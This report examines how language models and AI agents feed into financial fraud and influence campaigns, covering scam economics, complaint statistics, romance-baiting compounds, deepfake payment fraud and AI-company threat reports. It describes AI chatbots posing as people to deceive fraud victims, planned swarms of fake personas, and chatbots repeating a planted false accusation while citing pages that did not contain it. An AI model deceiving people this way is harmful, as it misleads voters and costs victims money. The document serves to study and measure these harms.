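# AI-driven misinformation and financial fraud, and how human resilience to them is tested

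## Two harms and why persuasive AI may increase them

Large language models are AI systems that learn from very large collections of text to produce ordinary language. They can answer whatever a person writes, so they can also argue, reassure, flatter and ask for things. A persuasive agent is a system that uses such a model to try to persuade people over many messages, choosing its own replies and sometimes using tools such as a web browser or a messaging account. Charities, political parties and health services have honest uses for persuasive agents, but most of the worry is about their dishonest use in influence campaigns and financial fraud. An influence campaign is an organised effort to shift public opinion, often with hidden authorship, and some campaigns spread false beliefs. Financial fraud means deceiving a person in order to take their money. How much worse AI makes either harm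 depends on what the systems can do, what they cost, and how well people resist an agent that approaches them.

### A campaign and a fraud

Suppose an operator wants the residents of a mid-sized city to believe, falsely, that a new water treatment plant is making children ill. The operator has several hundred social media accounts, each run by an AI agent and each with a name, a job and a history of posts about football and traffic. For weeks the agents post nothing of interest. Then one mentions a sick daughter, and another asks in a parents' group whether anyone else has noticed the taste of the water. The agents keep the versions of the story that draw replies and drop the rest. When a real resident objects, an agent replies within a minute, politely and at length. To someone scrolling past, neighbours seem to be reaching the same conclusion independently, and that impression is probably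 more persuasive than any single post.

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, call this a malicious AI swarm. They define it as a set of AI agents that keep persistent identities and memory, coordinate on a shared objective while varying tone and content, adapt in real time, need little human oversight, and can work across platforms. Such swarms are worrying because agreement among many people is informative only if they made up their minds separately, and a swarm fakes that independence. The threat is still a forecast. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, found no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms operating at scale. They expect mixed operations first, in which people supply strategy, local knowledge and credible accounts while models generate content in volume and translate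 it.

The fraud begins with a text message that seems to have gone to the wrong number. A retired teacher answers it, and the stranger, who calls himself Daniel, is good company. Over six weeks he asks about her knee operation and remembers her grandchildren's names. He mentions, without pressing, that he makes good money from cryptocurrency. She puts $500 into the trading site he uses, watches it grow, withdraws a little, and then puts in much more. When she tries to withdraw that larger sum, the site requires a fee.

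Romance-baiting is a fraud that builds a friendship or romance over weeks and then steers the victim into a fake investment. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from such operations and describe three stages: the hook (first contact and screening), the line (building trust) and the sinker (taking the money). The insiders said that junior staff handled the hook and the line, then passed the victim to senior specialists. Some fear that a single AI agent could carry out all three stages, but none of the insiders reported this.

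### Where the terms come apart

Persuasion is any attempt to change what a person believes or does by communicating with them. It need not be false or unfair. For example, a pharmacist can persuade a customer to get a vaccine by showing her the trial results.

Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or misleading a person's reasoning. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, distinguish it from rational persuasion by the process used. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons that the person can examine. Manipulation doesn't require false statements. A salesman who learns that a widower is lonely, and calls him every evening for a week before mentioning an extended warranty, may tell the truth about the warranty throughout. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language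 Statistics*, doubt that a clear line between the two exists in many cases, and give the selective use of facts as an example. This makes manipulative messages hard to count, because two honest coders can disagree about a one-sided argument made entirely of true claims.

Deception is deliberately causing someone to believe something false. Here too, the individual sentences can be mostly true. A caller correctly tells a bank customer her name, her bank and her last purchase, and warns her that fraud is common. His only false claim is that he works for the bank, so a fact-checker going claim by claim would pass nearly all of the call. Deception is not always fraud. The invented neighbours in the water campaign would deceive residents about who was speaking even if every claim about the plant were accurate.

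Misinformation means false or misleading claims, regardless of what the person passing them on knows or intends. An aunt who forwards a false rumour that the polling station has closed, to save her family the trip, spreads misinformation without meaning to deceive anyone. Many researchers reserve "disinformation" for the intentional kind, so the same rumour can be disinformation when someone posts it to deceive and only misinformation when someone who believes it shares it.

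"Deliberately" is an awkward word for software, and Jones and Bergen describe the dispute over whether language models have beliefs or intentions. Neither scenario above depends on the answer, because in both a person wants to make others believe something false or to get their money, and uses the agent to do it.

### The labour argument

Sending a million scam emails costs almost nothing, but talking to the people who answer is expensive. *LLMs and Phishing*, by Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan (Schneier on Security, April 2023), argues that this slow work of persuading people to pay limits scams far more than the number of first replies does, and that language models can do it. Scam operations now use a lot of labour. At least 300,000 people work in them under coercion, according to the UN human rights office figure reported in JURIST's *UN calls human trafficking for cyber-scam operations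 a ‘wicked problem’*. The industry takes in tens of billions of dollars a year, according to *UN report exposes torture, rape in Southeast Asia’s multi-billion-dollar scam centres* (Mishra, 2026).

Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, supplies the arithmetic. Let a scammer talk to *N* people, of whom a share *d* would pay. Each payer brings a net gain *G*, and each conversation with a non-payer loses its cost *C*. The profit is

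*N* × [*d* × *G* − (1 − *d*) × *C*],

which is positive only when

*d* > *C* / (*G* + *C*).

Suppose, using invented prices, that a victim loses $500 and a conversation with paid staff costs $1.50 (*C*). The net gain (*G*) is then $498.50, *G* + *C* is $500, and the break-even share is 1.50/500, or 0.3%, so three people in every thousand must pay. If AI holds the same conversation for $0.10, the break-even share falls to 0.10/500, or 0.02%, which is one person in 5,000.

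In a hypothetical scam that fools one person in a thousand, ten thousand conversations yield ten victims and $5,000. If staff hold those conversations at a cost of $15,000, the scammer loses $10,000 and presumably gives up. If AI holds them for $1,000, the scammer makes $4,000, even though people are no easier to fool and the AI is no more persuasive than the staff. The scam would still be profitable if the AI were only half as persuasive.

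Cheap conversation also changes whom a scammer pursues. Herley argues that scammers tell absurd stories to save labour, because sceptical people never reply and the scammer spends time only on the credulous. More generally, a scammer ranks prospects and stops when pursuing the next one would cost more than it is likely to bring in. Herley models a scammer who, shown one potential victim and one other person, picks the right one 90% of the time. With the invented prices and one potential victim per thousand people, the most profitable plan in that model at $1.50 is to pursue about 62% of the potential victims and 7% of everyone else. At $0.10, it is to pursue about 96% and 49%.

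The arithmetic is sound, but it assumes that conversation is the main cost. Herley himself points out that getting money out of the banking system takes people and effort. If accounts, phone numbers and similar expenses add $0.50 per target, the break-even share falls only from 0.4% to 0.12%, about a third of its old level instead of a fifteenth.

Whether trafficked labour is still cheaper than AI is also open to dispute. In interviews that ran into 2025, insiders told Gressel and colleagues that it was cheaper than paying for access to a model. However, Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, has since run short simulated scam chats for about 2.5 cents per payment. AI can also make each conversation cheaper without replacing the worker. ABC News' *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026), an Associated Press investigation, describes a trafficked man whose AI-based software let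 him chat with more than 100 people at once.

The argument is weaker for influence campaigns. A fraud needs only a handful of victims because it collects money from each, while a campaign usually needs to move many people and must compete for their attention. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues cite the 2016 Russian operation on Twitter as an illustration of the limits of human labour. Human staff ran the operation, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. These results fit at least as well with the view that the operation was limited by how little attention it could attract, which cheaper writing would not change.

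Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, built that objection into their estimates. A voter must receive a message before accepting it. Counting the cost of both steps, they estimated that chatbot persuasion costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, against $100 for ordinary campaign methods, a far smaller saving than fifteenfold. They also judged the ordinary methods much easier to scale. Jones and Bergen add that AI on both sides of a political argument might cancel out. This is less likely in fraud, because a victim seldom has a second chatbot arguing that she should keep her money.

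### From a model to a loss

Between a capable model and a harmed person lie several steps, and different kinds of research look at different ones.

| Step | In the fraud | In the campaign | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model is willing: it does the task instead of refusing | The agent plays Daniel | The agents write the neighbours' posts | Tests with simulated victims (AI models instructed to play the target) |
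| The approach reaches people | The text gets past spam filters | Posts appear in real feeds | Platform, police and complaint records |
| They engage | The teacher replies | Residents read and answer | The same records; mock scams (staged frauds in which nobody loses money) |
| They believe | She trusts Daniel and the site | They think the water is unsafe | Detection tests; persuasion experiments |
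| They act | She transfers money | They sign, vote or stop drinking the water | Experiments that record actions; mock scams |
| Nothing reverses the loss | The bank does not refund her | The correction fails, or comes after the vote | Bank and complaint records; later follow-up surveys |

The number of victims is the number of people reached multiplied by the share who continue at each step. In another invented example, a scam text reaches 100,000 people, 2% reply, 10% of those come to trust the sender, and a quarter of those pay, which makes 50 victims. An AI agent twice as good at winning trust would raise that to 100, and a spam filter that stops half the texts would bring it back to 50. A striking result at one step is therefore weak evidence about total harm unless the other steps are examined too.

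The last step gets too little attention. Herley counts a theft as a failure if the scammer cannot make it irreversible, because it takes effort and yields nothing. But victims of romance-baiting authorise the payments themselves, using their own devices and passwords, so the transfers look normal to a bank. According to a US Senate investigation cited in *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026), the three largest banks that own Zelle, a bank-transfer service, reimbursed victims of such scams 12% of the time in 2023. At that rate, 44 of the 50 victims above would bear the loss.

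Akbulut and colleagues measure propensity, which is how often a model uses manipulative tactics, and efficacy, which is how far people's beliefs or actions change as a result. Propensity belongs to the first step of the chain, and efficacy to the fourth and fifth. A third measure, the compliance rate, is the share of people who do what the persuader asks. Compliance rates from experiments are easy to misuse because the volunteers have already agreed to talk, so the persuader doesn't have to reach or engage them. Such a rate would be far too high for the general public, but it might be too low for people six weeks into a conversation with Daniel, because the scammer has dropped the doubters by then.

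AI-generated content measurably changes beliefs in experiments, yet the International AI Safety Report 2026 found little evidence of it manipulating people at scale, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. The chain can also explain this mismatch if few attempts get past one of its middle steps, but poor records of real-world cases would produce the same pattern.

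One harm does not depend on the chain. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argue that some operators may welcome being exposed, because news of a fake campaign can spread as much confusion as the campaign itself. Residents who never believed the claims about the water may still stop trusting strangers in the parents' group.

### Resilience and how to measure it

Susceptibility is how likely a person is to believe or comply with a deceptive approach. Resilience is broader than low susceptibility and has three parts: resisting deceptive approaches, continuing to accept honest ones, and recovering after a deception has worked. The second part matters because a man who hangs up on every caller is hard to scam but will also miss his bank's genuine warning that someone is emptying his account.

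The first two together require a measure of discernment, which is how well a person tells deceptive messages from honest ones, not how much they distrust messages in general. Imagine people who believe 40% of scam messages and 90% of honest ones, a gap of 50 points. One training course brings the figures to 20% and 88%, which widens the gap to 68 points. A second course brings them to 20% and 60%, a gap of only 40 points, so people are worse at telling the two kinds apart than they were before training. Because both courses halve belief in scams, they would look equally effective in a study that showed people only scams.

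Recovery means noticing what happened, telling the bank in time, correcting the false belief, and not falling for the next attempt. The last matters because, as Herley notes, people who have lost money to one scam may be more likely to be targeted by another that promises to get it back.

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) tested personalised scam emails on 101 participants, and 54% of those who received fully AI-written emails clicked on the links. Some people click on anything, so this figure is hard to interpret alone. A control group, included to show what happens without the AI-written emails, received ordinary scam emails from online databases, and 12% clicked. Emails written by human experts also had a 54% click rate, so the AI emails did far better than ordinary scams and no better than skilled people. This is the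 situation the labour argument describes, in which AI is as persuasive as skilled people at a lower price.

A study's results depend on what the control group receives. Chen and colleagues showed theirs an unrelated video, so their results measure the whole effect of a persuasive conversation. Akbulut and colleagues gave theirs one-sided information cards, a harder test that measures only what an AI adds to slanted written material.

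The difference between two percentages is measured in percentage points. A rise from 12% to 54% is an increase of 42 percentage points. It is also a 350% increase, and headline writers tend to use the second figure.

A confidence interval shows how much chance could have moved a result. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. Small groups give wide intervals. If the phishing researchers divided their 101 participants evenly among four kinds of email, each group had about 25 people, and the interval around 54% runs from roughly 35% to 72%. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) drew on thousands of conversations and found that AI moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than championship debaters did, with an interval from 3.1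 to 6.1. Coaching the debaters added 1.0 point, but the interval runs from −0.5 to 2.5, which includes zero, so the coaching may have had no effect.

Studies that use different scales often report effects in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. If answers on a 100-point scale average 50 with a standard deviation of 20, about two-thirds of people typically fall between 30 and 70. A conversation that moves the average by 5 points has an effect of 0.25 standard deviations, enough to raise a person from the middle of the group to above about 60% of it.

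## Fraud: what complaint records and scam workers report

In 2025 the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), the website where Americans report online crime, began counting complaints that mention AI. The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million. That is 2.2% of the roughly one million complaints that year and 4.3% of the $20.9 billion lost. Investment fraud accounted for most of the AI-related losses.

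| Losses reported to the FBI in 2025 | Total | In complaints that mention AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All crimes | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |
| Investment fraud | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise (tricking a firm into a payment) | $3.0 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $2.1 billion | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
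| People aged 60 and over, all crimes | $7.7 billion | $352 million | 4.5% |

The breakdown by crime type leaves out about $95 million of the AI-related losses, so the true shares for individual crime types may be a little higher.

### What the AI label measures

A complaint gets the label if it contains any reference to AI, so the count can include scams that didn't use AI and miss ones that did. If a man loses his savings on a fake trading site that advertised an "AI trading bot", his complaint counts even if the scammers never used AI. Such pitches are common enough that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has sued companies over false claims that their AI would make customers money. But a woman who spent two months reading well-translated messages from a stranger can't tell that a language model translated them, so her complaint doesn't mention AI and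 isn't counted.

The FBI thinks the second error is large. It compares the $632 million with the total for investment fraud and concludes that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. The comparison can't establish that, since the gap would look the same if most investment fraud used no AI. Testimony from scam workers is better evidence, and it supports the FBI.

Even when a complaint is correctly labeled as involving AI, the label doesn't show whether AI caused the loss. For example, a widower might exchange messages with a woman online for three months, have one short video call in which the scammer uses a deepfake of someone else's face, and then send $40,000. AI caused the loss if the call removed his last doubt, but not if he had already decided to pay, and he would write the same complaint in both cases.

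The size of the losses is also inconclusive, because complaints that mention AI more often involve investment fraud, where losses are very large. Investment fraud makes up a fifth of the AI complaints and only 7% of the FBI's other complaints. The average loss in AI complaints is about $39,900, nearly twice the $20,700 average for all complaints. Within investment fraud, the AI average is only about 22% higher ($145,000 against $118,500), and within romance fraud it is lower ($30,400 against $40,100).

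Total losses reported to the FBI also show no obvious jump after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. They were already growing by about 57% a year from 2020 to 2022, and then grew by about 27% a year from 2022 to 2025. In dollars, the yearly increase hardly changed, from about $3 billion to about $3.5 billion. This is weak evidence against a large effect of AI, because losses might have grown even more slowly without it, and the spread of cryptocurrency complicates the comparison.

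### The scams nobody reports

The FTC keeps a database of consumer fraud reports. It told Congress in *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026) that people filed 3 million reports for 2025 and lost $15.9 billion, about half of it to investment scams. Impostor scams were the most common complaint, with over a million reports and $3.5 billion in losses. These totals do not separate out scams that used AI. They also can't be added to the FBI's totals, because the FBI sends its complaints to the same database.

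Both agencies know only about people who come forward. For *United States of Scams* (2026), Gallup surveyed a representative sample of 5,173 American adults, and 472 said that they or someone in their household had lost money to a scam in 2025. Victims had reported only 13% of these scams to the FTC or federal law enforcement. In a separate survey, covered by the security professionals' association ASIS International, 15% of victims had gone to federal law enforcement.

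People report large losses more often than small ones. Gallup found that 3% of scams costing under $125 were reported to the federal agencies, against 20% of those costing $2,000 or more. Complaint records should therefore cover a larger share of the money than of the victims. Gallup estimated total losses at $68 billion, which would mean that the FTC heard about roughly 23% of the dollars lost. The 95% interval is wide, from $33 billion to $114 billion, because a few very large losses strongly affect the average. The FTC itself estimated losses of up to $195.9 billion for 2024, after allowing for unreported fraud.

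Unreported scams lower the totals, but they distort the AI share only if victims of AI-assisted scams report more or less often than other victims. The FBI's 4.3% could be somewhat too high, because mentions of AI cluster in investment fraud, where losses are large and may therefore be reported more often.

When Gallup asked directly, victims said that 12% of scams had included AI or a deepfake (synthetic audio, images or video that imitate a real person). The sample was small, so the figure could easily be 9% or 15%. It is much higher than the FBI's 2.2% of complaints, perhaps in good part because Gallup asked people who might never have mentioned AI unprompted. Respondents had to judge for themselves whether AI was involved, so their answers mix real deepfakes with suspicions and miss any deepfakes that were too convincing to notice. The 12% is also a share of scams, and the AI scams may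 have been larger or smaller than average, so 12% of $68 billion is not a sound estimate of the cost of AI fraud.

The survey includes people who were not fooled, which gives it an advantage over complaint records for judging resilience. About 41% of adults said that scammers contacted them at least once a day, and 6% lost money to a scam during the year. Most attempts evidently failed, but in 66% of the cases where one succeeded, the victim got nothing back.

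People aged 60 and over suffered 37% of all losses reported to the FBI, and 39% of the losses in complaints that mention AI. They lost $38,500 on average, compared with about $5,000 for people in their twenties. Gallup found similar rates of victimisation at every age, so older people probably lose more because they have more to lose, not because they are more gullible. Their total losses are very uncertain. According to Fox Business' *Older Americans lost up to $81.5B in the past year*, the FTC received reports of about $2.4 billion in losses from this age group in 2024 and estimated a true figure as high as $81.5 billion.

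### How a romance-baiting operation works

Cryptocurrency investment fraud is the costliest fraud in the FBI's records, with $7.2 billion in reported losses in 2025. According to the FBI, organised groups in Southeast Asia run most of it using trafficked labour, and romance-baiting is one of their main methods.

Gressel and colleagues give the fullest inside account of these operations. They spoke to 145 insiders and five victims. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level workers, most of them trafficking survivors, and 30 were higher up, including team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists.

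In the first stage, the hook, workers message strangers in bulk or wait for replies to fake dating profiles. One survivor had to learn each person's name, age, job, city, family background, hobbies, daily schedule and investment experience within the first few conversations. The team then dropped people who had little money, rarely replied or kept voicing doubts. This is a manual version of Herley's ranking of prospects. Workers then ask the promising prospects to move to an encrypted messaging app, where the dating site or social network can no longer see the conversation.

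The second stage, the line, takes weeks or months. The worker writes every day, mirrors the target's interests and tells a consistent life story. One survivor played a successful woman in her thirties who worked in the beauty industry. The managers had picked that trade because most men wouldn't ask about the details, and because a woman with her own money would not seem to want theirs. Workers copy much of this from scripts and are trained to give targets what one of them called "emotional value". The worker brings up investing gradually, as something the character happens to be good at and could teach.

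Then a senior specialist takes over for the sinker, which goes much as it did for the retired teacher. The scammers show the victim invented profits, pay out a small withdrawal, take larger deposits and finally demand fees. Some victims lose more to firms that promise to recover their money. The FBI received 10,516 complaints about such recovery scams in 2025.

Gressel and colleagues mapped one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, using floor plans sketched by survivors and figures confirmed by the division's personnel staff. About 87% of the staff (some 260 people) worked on the hook and the line. The other 13% handled the final stage, management, money laundering and technology. The researchers take the 87% as the share of scam labour that AI could readily automate. That claim goes further than their evidence, a headcount from a single division, which shows how labour was divided but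 not whether a model could do the work well. The same team examined that question in a week-long experiment with volunteers.

### What the workers use AI for

From late 2024, the team also asked 34 insiders about AI, and all of them said their operation used ChatGPT every day. At least three-quarters described each of three routine uses: polishing the tone of messages, translating them, and drafting replies from chat history the worker pasted in. Face-swapping software for brief video calls was equally common. Fewer than 35% described anything closer to automation, such as generating varied opening messages or helping one worker answer several victims at once.

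These 34 people are not a random sample. The researchers found them through charities, survivor networks and their own contacts, and insiders from similar compounds would tend to give similar answers. Still, their unanimity suggests that AI plays a part in more than 7% of investment fraud. If half of the $7.2 billion went to operations that work this way, AI had some role in $3.6 billion of losses, nearly six times the amount in the investment complaints that mention AI. Victims would seldom know, because AI mostly helps with grammar and translation.

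However, AI can have some role in a scam without making much difference to it. The compounds already had scripts, training and quotas, and were taking billions, before they had language models. AI most plausibly helped them reach more people. The insiders described colleagues writing to people in Arabic, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian, languages that few of the workers can have known well. That could increase the number of victims even if no individual became easier to persuade.

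AI developers also see these operations when scammers use their products. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network near the Cambodian city of Poipet that ran investment, romance, gambling and fake police scams. Its members used the company's chatbot, ChatGPT, to build personas, translate conversations and forge documents. They also used it to help manage the coerced workers whom AI might one day replace, keeping records of their debts, salary deductions and fines, and translating discussions that appeared to concern detention and escape attempts.

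Another network, which OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) calls "False Witness", ran a recovery scam. It invented at least six law firms and produced fake bar association cards to go with them. Its most common request to OpenAI's models was still for translation.

Neither case shows much about harm. OpenAI can see what the scammers type but not what their victims do, and it says it cannot verify the losses the scammers mention. Scammers have reasons to exaggerate these to their bosses. OpenAI also cannot see models that criminals run on their own computers, so its cases cover only the scammers it caught among those willing to use a monitored service.

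### A video call in Hong Kong

The best-known deepfake payment fraud relied on a message and a video call rather than a long relationship with the victim. In early 2024, Hong Kong police reported that a finance employee at a multinational firm, later identified as the British engineering company Arup, had received a message about a secret transaction, supposedly from the chief financial officer in London. The employee suspected a scam, but then joined a video conference in which all the other participants were deepfakes of the finance chief and other colleagues. The employee went on to make 15 transfers worth HK$200 million, about US$25 million.

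In this case AI probably did make the difference, because the employee had doubts and the call overcame them. The check that failed was a reasonable one, since seeing several familiar faces used to be good evidence of who was asking. But people planned the fraud, chose the target and used the deepfakes to make the request convincing.

In 2025 the FBI recorded 135 business email compromise complaints that mentioned AI, with combined losses of $30 million. A single loss the size of Arup's would have nearly doubled that total, so a sharp rise or fall next year could mean very little.

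### Whether AI runs any fraud alone

In every case so far, AI helped people commit fraud. An AI that finds a victim, wins her trust and takes her money without human help would be a different threat, because the number of frauds would no longer depend on the number of scam workers.

The closest documented case is "Date Bait", a scam aimed at young men in Indonesia that OpenAI traced to Cambodia. Social media advertisements for a fake dating service led to an AI chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist. The chatbot asked each man what kind of woman and relationship he wanted, then sent him to the messaging app Telegram. There, human operators joined in, using ChatGPT and some automated messaging. A "mentor" pressed the man to complete a series of paid tasks, and the staff estimated how much they could extract from him at the end. OpenAI thinks the network was probably defrauding hundreds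 of people a month. The chatbot had replaced workers in the first stage of the scam, where conversations are short and most fail. OpenAI credits much of the engagement to the targeted advertisements, not to the AI.

This fits what the insiders described. Gressel and colleagues heard of automation in the hook and increasingly in the early part of the line, but nobody reported a line or a whole scam that ran without people. Insiders called the last stage, the sinker, too critical to hand over. This makes economic sense because the sinker takes few hours and brings in all the money, so automating it would save little in wages and risk months of work if the model made a mistake. The researchers expect people to keep doing this stage even after AI has taken over most of the chatting.

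It is less clear how reassuring the absence of a fully automated case should be. The interviews ended in 2025, and trafficked labour may no longer be cheaper than AI. A fully automated scam would also be hard to detect from these sources. A victim's complaint would look like any other, an operation without workers would leave no survivors to interview, and if the model ran on the criminals' own machines, its developer would have no account to ban.

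## Misinformation: what records of real campaigns show

Influence campaigns have no equivalent of the FBI's complaint count. Scam victims eventually learn that their money is gone and may tell the police, but someone who believes a false story about a politician has nothing to report. The public record therefore consists of the cases that AI companies, social media platforms, researchers and journalists happen to catch.

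Distinguishing output, reach and effect makes these cases easier to interpret. Output is what a campaign makes, such as posts, articles, videos and fake accounts. Reach is how many people see it. Effect is how much those people's beliefs or actions differ from what they would have been without the campaign.

The number of posts a campaign produces is a poor guide to how many people see them. OpenAI (2025) caught an Iranian operation, STORM-2035, generating tweets for accounts that posed as Latinos and praised Iran's military strength. A typical tweet got 150 to 350 views and no likes, shares or comments. A Russia-linked fake video about a Texas Senate candidate got more than 850,000 views in its first day. STORM-2035 would have needed roughly 2,400 to 5,700 typical tweets to match that. View counts are also a poor guide to a campaign's influence, since viewers may disbelieve what they see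 or may have believed it already.

### Most campaigns reach almost nobody

OpenAI rates the campaigns it finds on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. According to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024), a 1 means a campaign stayed within a single community or platform, and a 6 means it led to a policy response or to action such as violence. The scale measures how far a campaign travelled and who reacted to it, but not how many people it convinced.

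Few campaigns score above 2. None of the five that OpenAI reported in May 2024 did. The following year, STORM-2035 scored 1, as did a cluster of accounts that resembled earlier Chinese operations and spread false claims that someone had compromised ChatGPT users' data. OpenAI found little or no engagement with most of the cluster's posts. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, gave the likely reason in a report carried by Michigan Public (2024). He said AI helps operators write more and translate better, but doesn't put their work in front of people in a way that seems credible.

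In October 2026 OpenAI reported two campaigns that had done better, "Bogus Bylines" and "Dark Clark", and rated them 4 and 5. The table lists them with STORM-2035 and the Texas video. No published account of these four campaigns includes a measurement of their effect on opinion.

| Campaign | Who ran it | What the AI did | Known reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| STORM-2035 tweets (2025) | Iran-linked operators | Wrote the tweets | 150–350 views for a typical tweet |
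| Bogus Bylines (2025–26) | Iranian operators, probably for hire | Polished articles and pitches; wrote social media comments | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen small and medium outlets; few reactions |
| Dark Clark (reported 2026) | Russian operators | Wrote reports to superiors; made some of the fakes | Press coverage, official denials, a response from a European politician |
| Talarico video (2026) | Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group | Probably generated the video | Over 850,000 views in a day; three AI tools repeated the claim |

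### Seven reporters who did not exist

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes both October cases. In Bogus Bylines, the operators invented seven journalists, supposedly from the United States and other Western countries, and used ChatGPT to pitch and polish long articles, mostly about the war between the US and Iran. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026), the articles appeared from July 2025 to October 2026 and became more frequent once the war began. One of the seven, "Ervin B. Hoskins", claimed to be an American freelance writer, but Instagram's data placed his account in Iran.

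Almost 100 articles over 15 months is six or seven a month, which one busy human freelancer could manage. AI seems to have contributed fluency more than volume. In NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, says the writing felt authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, and that an Iranian operation would have found this much harder a few years ago.

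It is less clear how many editors the operation fooled. At least one of the personas posted in the community section of Daily Kos, a progressive American site, but anyone can sign up to post there and staff don't review posts before publication. The Middle East Monitor, a British outlet, is a better example of editors being fooled, as it published at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors. The articles drew few comments or shares.

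Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, calls the articles fabricated news stories. The reporters were fabricated, but the articles under their names, like the claims attributed to the invented neighbours in the water campaign, weren't necessarily false.

### A think tank with real employees

Dark Clark secretly ran a Latin American think tank, the Social Research Center, to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region and influence local politics. The center's supposed leader, Mia Clark, was an AI-made persona. Real employees, who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians, produced most of its original content.

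The operators also made fake clips. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (Johnson, 2026) describes an audio clip in which Ukraine's consul in Ecuador seemed to insult Ecuadorians. In another clip, which appeared during anti-government protests in Bolivia in May 2026, a supposed employee of the state water company warned that the government was about to declare an emergency and shut off the water to La Paz. The government issued a denial.

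Dark Clark's widest reach came from a trick in Peru. The operatives reported to their superiors that they had posed as a regional education authority and got schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a wartime nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet confirmed that one school held such an event. A Polish news report followed, and then a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring Bandera's admirers from entering Poland. NPR reports that this political response is why OpenAI considers the operation the widest-reaching it has found.

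The rating of 5 probably makes the campaign look more persuasive than it was. A far-right politician with a grievance about Bandera may not have needed convincing. Much of the account also comes from the operatives' own reports, and OpenAI found that they sometimes took credit for events they hadn't caused, much as scam workers may exaggerate victims' losses to their bosses.

The case is also not good evidence of what AI adds. The operatives used ChatGPT mostly for those reports, and AI-made fakes were a minority of their work. The campaign that spread furthest relied on hired people, the impersonation of an authority and an old quarrel between Poles and Ukrainians.

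### What an AI company can see

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to a news report carried by WDBO, a Florida radio station, nine of the cases were influence cases, from Russia, Iran, Turkey and several other regions. The report quotes Anthropic's explanation that it may see an operation "while the operation is still being built". Early detection helps stop a campaign, but a campaign caught at that stage has produced plenty of output and reached no one.

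Once a campaign is public, the company's investigators can search for the text it generated and read the public counts of views and likes. These counts don't distinguish persuadable voters from bots, foreign readers or people who shared the post to mock it. Neither the chat logs nor the counts record changes of opinion, so threat reports can describe a campaign's output in detail and estimate its reach roughly, but they can rarely show its effect.

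Each company also sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes Russian accounts that tried to use its models while making videos for YouTube with other companies' AI tools. As with scammers, operators who run their own models don't appear in the cases, and careless operators are more likely to appear. Linvill points out that the Dark Clark operatives were caught partly because they asked ChatGPT to write their memos. The low ratings might therefore understate what the best campaigns achieve.

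Election results don't show whether a disinformation campaign changed votes. The Bloomberg story *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) reports that Anthropic disabled accounts that used its model Claude to produce material for Russian state media. Some of it amplified fabricated claims about Maia Sandu, Moldova's president, before the country's 2025 parliamentary election. Sandu's party won, but it might have won by more without the campaign.

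Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) describes leaked internal documents suggesting that GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company, was using generative AI to build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Such documents are good evidence of what a company wants to do, but much weaker evidence that its operations work, because a contractor has an incentive to impress its clients.

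Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, came closer to measuring effect. They studied a Russia-linked propaganda site before and after it adopted AI. The site began to publish more, on a wider range of subjects, and people in a survey experiment found the AI-assisted articles about as persuasive as the older ones. This is a gain for the site's owners, of the kind we would expect from the labour argument. But the researchers gave participants the articles to read, so the experiment can't show whether anyone would otherwise have come across the extra ones.

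### How a chatbot comes to repeat a planted story

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared online falsely accusing James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, of misconduct. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, the video was probably AI-generated, and X suspended the account that posted it within about a day. Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, and other researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, a group with a long history of fake whistleblower videos.

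NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, found that by the next morning Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the false claim when asked whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, also repeated the claim, citing pages that didn't mention it.

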